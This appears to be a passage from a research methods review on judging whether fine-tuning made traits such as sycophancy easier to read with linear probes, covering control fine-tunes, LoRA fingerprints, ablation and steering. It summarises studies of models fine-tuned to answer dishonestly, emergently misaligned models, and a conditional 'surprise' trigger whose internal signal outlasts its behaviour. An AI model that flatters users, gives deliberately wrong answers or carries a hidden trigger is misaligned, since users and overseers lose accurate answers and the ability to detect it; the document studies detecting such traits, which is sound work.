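The probe ranks every rival trial correctly at $\alpha = 0.51$ and every one backwards at $\alpha = 0.49$, so a slight difference between two fits can move the AUROC from 1 to 0.

Fine-tuning could cause the same reversal by slightly changing how strongly the model represents each property. Jayabahu's experiment varied only the prompt, so it doesn't measure how often this happens after fine-tuning. But it shows that good validation results on both models don't rule out the reversal if the two properties match throughout the training data.

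A refitted probe sometimes does better than a frozen one. Jayabahu also trained probes on ally and rival conversations together, which separates the truth from the prescribed answer. One such probe, trained on a game whose prompt stated the number, fell to 0.282 when applied unchanged to a game in which the model had to work the number out from a comparison. Probes refitted on the second game reached 1.000 by layer 24. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results. When they disagree, the researcher needs examples in which the trait and its rivals take different values, such as the conflict cells described earlier.

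### Fine-tuning on data without the trait

Unlike nuisance probes, a control fine-tune can show what fine-tuning of any kind would have done to the trait probe. The researcher trains another copy of the original model with the same method, settings and number of examples, but on data without the trait, and then runs the same probes on it.

Version B gained 0.61 more on sycophancy than on the nuisances. Suppose a control model is fine-tuned on ordinary candid conversations, and its sycophancy probe rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while its length and sentence-form probes again reach 0.79 and 0.75. Its gain on sycophancy then exceeds its gain on the nuisances by $0.54 - 0.06 = 0.48$. Most of version B's 0.61 would therefore have appeared without any sycophantic examples, perhaps because training on conversations makes users' opinions easier to read. Only about 0.13 would be attributable to the sycophantic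 data.

How much a control fine-tuning run shows depends on its data. Training on random text controls for the effect of fine-tuning in general. For sycophancy, training on candid replies to the same users, matched in length and format, also controls for topic and conversational style. The best control data would differ from the sycophantic data only in whether the replies flatter.

Sturgeon and colleagues used a control of this kind to test whether the truth scores of emergently misaligned models had moved only because of the extra training. They trained other models to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and number of examples. At 7,049 examples, the relevant falsehoods moved towards the truth by +0.17 in the Lovelace version of Llama and +0.44 in the misaligned version. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures were −0.05 and +0.29. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain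 the difference at 7,049 examples. At 4,000 examples, however, the Qwen control moved slightly more than the misaligned model, by +0.07 against +0.03.

The comparison is not perfectly matched, because it uses statements Lovelace would have believed for one model and falsehoods about historical atrocities for the other. Results may also vary between training runs, since elsewhere in the study a Llama model trained on 7,049 examples of harmful medical advice shows a shift of +0.28, not +0.44. Repeating both kinds of training with several random seeds would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

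### A probe that separates models

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* used control fine-tunes to study a different kind of probe. For each of five base models, with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, the study used LoRA to train an "honest" version on correct answers and a "dishonest" version on plausible wrong ones. It then trained a probe to distinguish the two versions by their activations. AUROC was at least 0.9997 for all five models.

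The control used two more copies of each model, fine-tuned on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe told these two copies apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. The study calls this trace of training a LoRA fingerprint.

Both probes separate models, not prompts. A sycophancy probe compares sycophantic and candid replies inside one model, so it can't use a fingerprint that is the same for every reply. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $f$ to every activation. A frozen probe's score becomes

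$$w \cdot (h + f) + b = s + w \cdot f$$

All scores shift by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same. The fingerprint becomes a problem when the positive examples come from one model and the negative examples come from another.

That problem affects the study's measure of improvement. Before fine-tuning, probes separated the honest and dishonest conditions with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. Both conditions came from the same model in each case, so the probes must have used differences between the texts. After fine-tuning, the two conditions also came from different models, and the AUROC rose to about 1. A probe could achieve that result by detecting only which model was used, as the unrelated copies show. The study warns that the rise doesn't prove a stronger representation of honesty.

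The paper concludes that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely separate, because their directions had an average absolute cosine of only 0.02 to 0.05. But any two fine-tuned models may differ along a direction unique to that pair. The direction separating the two control copies would then have a low cosine with the direction separating the honest and dishonest versions, even if the latter reflected only a fingerprint. Comparing the directions from several unrelated pairs of models would show whether they share a fingerprint that could be removed.

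The probes also transferred well to questions from school and university subjects, with an AUROC above 0.99 for four of the five models. A fingerprint would explain this equally well, since the same two models produced the activations. But on reworded versions of the original questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. This is puzzling, because rewording a question doesn't change which model processes it. The researchers had lost their original computing setup and may have trained the models for this test with different settings, so it is hard to say what the fall means.

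A cleaner experiment would pass both correct and incorrect answers through each fine-tuned model and fit a separate probe for each model. The model's fingerprint would then be the same in both classes.

### Gains that came from the probe's training

A probe's accuracy can also rise because fine-tuning made the probe easier to train. Suppose that fine-tuning doubles every activation. A logistic regression can then give the same scores with weights half as large, and its penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ falls to a quarter. The same $\lambda$ now restrains the probe less, so accuracy can change even though the activations hold the same information. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance in both models solves this case. More generally, the researcher should search for the probe's best training settings separately on each model, with the same range and number of attempts.

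In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) studied BIOT and CBraMod, two models that process EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Dani and Liebe had reported that further training on unlabelled recordings raised the AUROC of seizure probes by 36.2 points for BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod, on a scale of 0 to 100.

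In Dani and Liebe's released code, the further training started by default from random weights, while the baseline probe used the pretrained model, so the comparison changed both the starting weights and the training. The test set contained only two patients, and on these a probe on a randomly initialized BIOT happened to score 90.1, against 55.0 for one on the pretrained version. The CBraMod probe also wrongly read a layer meant for reconstructing the input and left dropout switched on. When Johny and Sankoorikal started from the pretrained weights and read the model's proper output, the gains became −0.6 and +0.01 points. They couldn't reproduce the original table as a whole, so these faults may not fully explain its results.

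On another dataset, further training seemed to improve BIOT's seizure probe by 9.2 points when every probe had the same fixed training schedule. The gain fell to 1.7 points after a search over 30 settings with up to 500 passes through the data. The search raised the baseline from 51.3 to 73.6, so the original comparison was largely between two badly trained probes.

They also repeated the further training on random noise with the same mean and spread as the recordings. With the fixed schedule, training on noise produced 7.6 points of the 9.2-point gain. The model can't have learned anything about brains from noise, so most of the apparent gain didn't depend on the content of the recordings.

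These results don't rule out small benefits. Of 18 comparisons with carefully tuned probes, 12 supported a difference of less than 3 points in either direction and 6 were inconclusive. For trait probes, the equivalent of the noise control would be a model fine-tuned on scrambled text. This is a cruder control than candid conversations, but if a sycophancy probe gained as much accuracy from scrambled text, sycophancy wouldn't be needed to explain the gain.

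### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that don't require training another model, since any of them may explain the gain.

1. Confirm that the comparison is sound. Both models should read the same texts, none of them from the fine-tuning data, with the same pooling and with dropout off. The fine-tuned model must have started from the same weights that serve as the baseline.
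2. Tune the probes equally on both models and refit them. If the trait probe's gain disappears, it came from the probe's training. Random-label controls should stay near chance on both models.
3. Refit the nuisance control probes and calculate the difference of gains, with an interval. Report every gain separately, and repeat the calculation with another pooling method.
4. Apply the frozen probes in both directions. A disagreement between frozen and refitted probes calls for examples in which the trait and the nuisance conflict.
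5. Measure the trait probe's nuisance sensitivity on both models, using edited texts where possible. This can reveal a nuisance that has become more influential even though its own control probe has barely gained.
6. Train the control fine-tunes, ideally several with different seeds, and repeat the earlier steps on them. This is the most expensive check, and the only one that shows how much of the trait probe's gain would have appeared without the trait in the data.

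## Why might behaviour stay the same when a trait has become easier to read?

Suppose fine-tuning has made a sycophancy probe more accurate, and neither the nuisance probes nor a control fine-tune can account for the gain, but the model flatters users no more often than before. These results are compatible because a probe tests whether a researcher can read sycophancy from the activations, while behaviour depends on how the model's later layers use them. The behavioural test may also have missed a real change.

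### Four explanations

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model recognises sycophancy in text without acting on it | The model judges other people's replies more accurately, and removing the trait from its activations harms those judgements but doesn't change its own answers |
| Later layers don't use the direction | Neither steering along the direction nor fully removing the trait changes any output more than a random edit does |
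| The change is too small to alter the output | Flattering answers become slightly more probable, and a stronger push along the same direction produces flattery |
| The behavioural test is too weak or uses the wrong prompts | The test misses flattery in a model known to flatter, or other prompts reveal a difference |

More than one of these explanations can be true. It would be quite natural for a model to detect flattery without producing it, since giving a candid answer may require detecting that the user is seeking praise.

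A probe can also become more accurate while the average activation of each class stays the same, because AUROC depends on the spread of the scores as well as the gap between the classes. Suppose the scores follow bell curves, and the average scores of sycophantic and candid texts are 1 apart. If the standard deviation within each class falls from 0.84 to 0.55 and both averages stay the same, the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90. A later layer that responds in proportion to the score would still respond just as strongly to each class on average.

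Even if the scores shift, the written answers may not show it. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a flattering answer from −3 to −2.5, which raises its probability from 4.7% to 7.6%. A model that always gives its most probable answer will behave as before. A model that samples its answers will give about five flattering replies to 100 prompts before fine-tuning and about eight after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing the log-odds directly is a more sensitive test.

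### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy warned against assuming that a property is relevant to a task because a probe can decode it accurately. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), Elazar and colleagues found that a property's probing accuracy need not correlate with its importance for the task.

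In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) looked for such a correlation across 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to identify which words in a sentence depend on each other. To measure behaviour, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", where the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

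They also trained a control probe on a label unrelated to syntax. The label was the distance between two words in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. If some models simply have better activations, which improve both their probe scores and their grammar, then the control probe's score should also predict grammatical performance.

None of the syntax probes significantly predicted overall performance. For the best-known type of probe, a model whose probe scored 10 points higher did 1.3 points better on BLiMP (p = 0.117). This implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 3.0 points, so the data don't exclude a moderate relation.

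Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, anaphor agreement, had a significant relation with any syntax probe. Anaphor agreement is the matching of words like "himself" and "herself" to the noun they refer to, and two of the three probes predicted performance on it. The control probe doesn't explain this result, since adding it to the regression barely changed the slope for the best-known probe, from 0.165 to 0.168. But the control probe did significantly predict performance on irregular word forms. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a warning that a single correlation between a probe and a task can be spurious.

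A comparison between models can't show whether any one model uses its syntactic information. The study therefore also tested whether, within each model, the probe recovered sentence structure better for the pairs the model got right than for those it got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs showed a significant difference in at least five models. For most sets and models, the probe's success on a sentence poorly predicted the model's success on it.

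### Steering and ablation

Besides steering, researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by ablation, which removes the direction from the activations. They usually subtract each activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. Successful steering shows that a push along this direction can change behaviour, but such a push might never occur in the model's ordinary computation. A successful ablation is better evidence that the model ordinarily relies on something the ablation removed.

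Both tests need random controls, because any edit to the activations may disturb the output. For steering, the random directions should have the same length as the trait direction and be applied at the same layer and tokens. Ablation needs a stricter control, because activations usually vary little along a random direction, so removing one changes almost nothing. *Refit the Probe* also used random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. The models lost at most 0.4% of their above-chance accuracy when these were removed, so where ablating the probe's direction lowered accuracy, the amount of variation removed could not explain it.

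Tiwari and colleagues used ablation to study a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer wrongly, then asked whether factual statements were true or false. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. To see which parts of the activation were responsible for this separation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384.

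They ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction and by how strongly a small change in it affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 16 features in the two rankings had only two in common. They then removed different parts of the activation and counted how many answers changed:

| Part removed | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |
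| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6 |
| 16 features that ranked highly in both lists | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. Alignment was a poor guide because a feature's contribution to the score is its alignment multiplied by its activity, so a closely aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little.

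The paper's title overstates this result. Removing the probe's direction changed almost a fifth of the answers, so the direction did affect behaviour. But the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify which features mattered.

When the researchers removed 16 of the shared features in a test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features seem to support the answer "True" whether or not it is correct, so the effect was also not a change in honesty.

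### Removing one direction is not enough

Ablating a sycophancy direction can leave behaviour unchanged even when the model uses information about sycophancy, because it may store that information elsewhere too. *Refit the Probe* illustrates this with a two-number activation. Suppose a model stores a label $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first number. Ablation gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second number, and so can the rest of the model.

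A direction contaminated by a nuisance makes this worse. In the earlier example, where long replies were more often sycophantic, the probe had the direction $a + 0.8\,b$. Removing it from the activations leaves

$$a - \frac{a + 0.8\,b}{1.64} \approx 0.39\,a - 0.49\,b$$

of the original trait vector $a$. This remainder is 62% as long as $a$, so sycophantic and candid replies still differ clearly after the ablation.

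The study tested the problem on small networks trained on symbol puzzles. In one puzzle, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd. In another, it tracks the result of a series of permutations. Removing the probe's direction lowered performance on these two puzzles by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the networks didn't need it. But a newly fitted probe was as accurate as the old one. For one network, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

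A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what is left, and repeats. In the study, this continued until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions had been removed. The networks now lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine out of ten combinations of puzzle and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 3.9%, so the networks needed information that had looked unused.

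The random control matters even more when the researcher removes many directions. On a third puzzle, about nested brackets, a transformer lost 59% of its above-chance accuracy when 100 random directions were removed. In a fairer comparison that removed 32 directions, it lost 83% of that accuracy when the directions came from the probes and 4% when they were random.

One of the 60 training runs showed the pattern expected if the network had stopped using the information. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, and the network solved the puzzle as well as before. This doesn't prove disuse, because the information could remain in a form that no linear probe can read. The method is also harder to apply to bigger models. In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, removing up to 256 directions reduced probes to chance in only 4 of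 16 cases. Most trait probes are for models at least ten times larger.

### A direction that controls choices

Sometimes a probe's direction does have a large effect. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered two models a choice between two tasks, and fitted a utility score for each task to these choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of its prompt. For Gemma-3-27B, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the probe was trained on no tasks from the same topic.

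They steered the choice by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. The push was small, at most 6% of the average activation length. Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time with the strongest push, and about 1% when they reversed it. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

The probe for the second model, Qwen-3.5-122B, was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 on new tasks, but steering along its direction produced no comparable effect. Higher probe accuracy is therefore not a reason to expect a larger effect on behaviour.

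It is less clear why steering failed. Perhaps Qwen doesn't use this direction, or perhaps Gilg and colleagues steered along it in the wrong way. They note that steering at a single layer may work differently in Qwen because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token. A failed steering attempt is as hard to interpret as a failed ablation.

Steering at the wrong layer can also produce a false null. In Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. *Refit the Probe* found a similar mismatch in a 12-layer model, where the bracket probe was most accurate at layer 11 but ablation hurt the model's performance most at layer 7. A researcher who steers only at the probe's best layer may miss an effect at an earlier layer.

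Steering in both directions is also useful. When both tasks were harmless and the researchers edited only one of them, steering down strongly enough decided the choice, but steering up gave only a small boost. They suspect that Gemma already valued most of these tasks highly. Similarly, a stronger sycophancy signal could hardly increase flattery in a model that already flatters almost every user. Weakening the signal would still show whether it affects flattery.

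### A trigger that outlasted its behaviour

An informal experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct tracked a behaviour and its internal signal through two rounds of fine-tuning. Each prompt contained invented details about a user and a request to explain a topic. In the first round, the model learned to include a form of the word "surprise" in its explanation only if the user's details met a set of conditions on gender, employment, age and so on. In the second, it was trained on ordinary explanations regardless of the details. The researcher fitted new probes at each stage to predict whether the conditions held.

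| Stage | Best probe accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | Not yet trained |
| After the first round | 100% | Correct in about 99% of cases |
| After the second round | About 90% | Almost completely gone |

Longer training in the second round lowered the probe's accuracy to about 85%, still above the original 74%. The trigger was therefore easier to read than in the original model, although it no longer affected the model's behaviour. This fits the idea that the model still computed whether the conditions held but did not use the result.

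The researcher was more cautious and called the experiment mostly uninformative. It isn't clear what a model is computing when a probe on it is 90% accurate. The original model already represented some of the details, such as gender, which made the 74% baseline hard to interpret, and the researcher would have preferred meaningless features such as random ID numbers. The model had also learned the conditions from deliberate training, whereas a worrying trait would more likely appear by accident. The experiment used LoRA on a fairly small model, and full fine-tuning of a larger one might remove more of the signal. It didn't include steering or ablation, so we don't know whether later layers used what was left of the signal.

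### Making a behavioural null informative

Behaviour may seem unchanged because the test was too small to detect a change. Suppose the original model flatters users on 20% of prompts and a rise to 25% would matter. If the researcher tests each model on 200 separate prompts and finds no difference, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points. A real rise of five points would be statistically significant only about 22% of the time.

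To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, each model needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

independent prompts, or about 1,090 in this case. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce that number considerably. If 7% of the prompts begin to produce flattery after fine-tuning and 2% stop, the net rise is still five points, but about 275 shared prompts are enough. The report of the result should give the interval, so that readers can see which changes it rules out.

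Even a large sample won't reveal a change in flattery if the prompts don't elicit flattery or the scoring misses it. To check for both faults, the researcher can use a positive control, which means running the same test on a model that should show the behaviour, such as one fine-tuned on openly sycophantic replies, and confirming that the score rises. A mildly sycophantic model makes a better control than an extreme one, because the test has to detect a change of the size that matters.

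He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, included a positive control in a study of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They gave Llama-2-7B one prompt with correctly labelled examples and another with the labels shuffled. Their internal measure was the distance between the two attention patterns at the last token, rather than a probe. Their behavioural measure was accuracy with correct labels minus accuracy with shuffled labels, which should be positive if the model learns from the examples.

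They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to make the attention distance as large as possible. It rose from 0.516 to 1.413, almost the mathematical maximum of $\sqrt{2}$. On a question-answering test, however, accuracy was one percentage point lower with correct examples than with shuffled ones.

Behaviour may have stayed the same because the training rewarded any difference between the two attention patterns, whether or not the model attended to anything useful. Before fine-tuning, the token that received most attention was a label 58% of the time. Afterwards it was a label only 26% of the time, and otherwise mostly punctuation, formatting or other words in the examples.

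He and Hu used a second test to check that they could detect in-context learning at all. In this test, the model had to learn arbitrary labels from the examples. The original model scored 66.9% with correct examples and 36.3% with swapped labels. All four fine-tuned versions also did clearly better with correct examples.

This shows that the second test works, but the null result came from the first. On the question-answering test, all four versions scored within four points of zero, including three whose attention had hardly changed. The test therefore didn't detect in-context learning in any of them, perhaps because it was too hard. It was also imprecise. He and Hu estimate a standard error of up to 4.6 points for each measurement, so the final result of −1 point has an interval of about −10 to +8.

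The second test, the only one shown to work, even points in the opposite direction. The version with the most altered attention gained the most from correct examples, at 35.2 points, compared with 18.8 for a version with ordinary fine-tuning, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. But its gain was not clearly larger than the original model's 30.6, and most of the training runs had only one seed. Its accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark also fell from 37.1% to 27.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

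### When behaviour improves and the probe does not

The opposite can also happen. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. The model's first-try accuracy on school maths problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

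At each checkpoint, Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic errors in the model's own correct solutions and trained probes to tell the altered solutions from the originals. When the error was adding 3 to a number in the calculation, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840. It varied just as little for two other kinds of error. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed which answers the model gives first, but not how it represents reasoning errors.

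They supported the null result with a positive control. Using the same procedure, they trained a probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance at the intermediate steps. So the method can detect some effects of training, and it detected them at the final answer, where the behaviour changed.

However, this control detects a different kind of change, similar to the LoRA fingerprints described earlier. Telling two checkpoints apart doesn't show that the error probes would have detected a modest improvement in how the model represents errors. Each of their AUROCs had a margin of about ±0.044, so a rise of 0.05 between two checkpoints could have gone unnoticed. At layer 6, the average AUROC in a follow-up analysis was already 0.983, leaving almost no room to rise.

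One of the three error types may also have shown a slight trend. Bangera and Gupta describe its drift as indistinguishable from zero, but they report an $R^2$ of 0.345. If that figure comes from a straight line fitted to the 13 checkpoints, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.035. With three error types, one such result could easily be chance, and the AUROC varied by only 0.033.

The behavioural evidence is also limited, because the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of training and the study can't show what changed before then. Bangera and Gupta gave the model 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, and the share it solved at least once rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They present this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but the rise amounts to only three problems. The 94.5% is better evidence, since it shows that the model could already solve most of the problems at the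 first checkpoint. It doesn't show whether the model could do so before RLVR began.

A closer positive control would be to train one copy of the model to spot arithmetic errors and check whether the error probe's AUROC rises. If it does, an unchanged AUROC during RLVR would be much stronger evidence that the model's representation of errors stayed the same.
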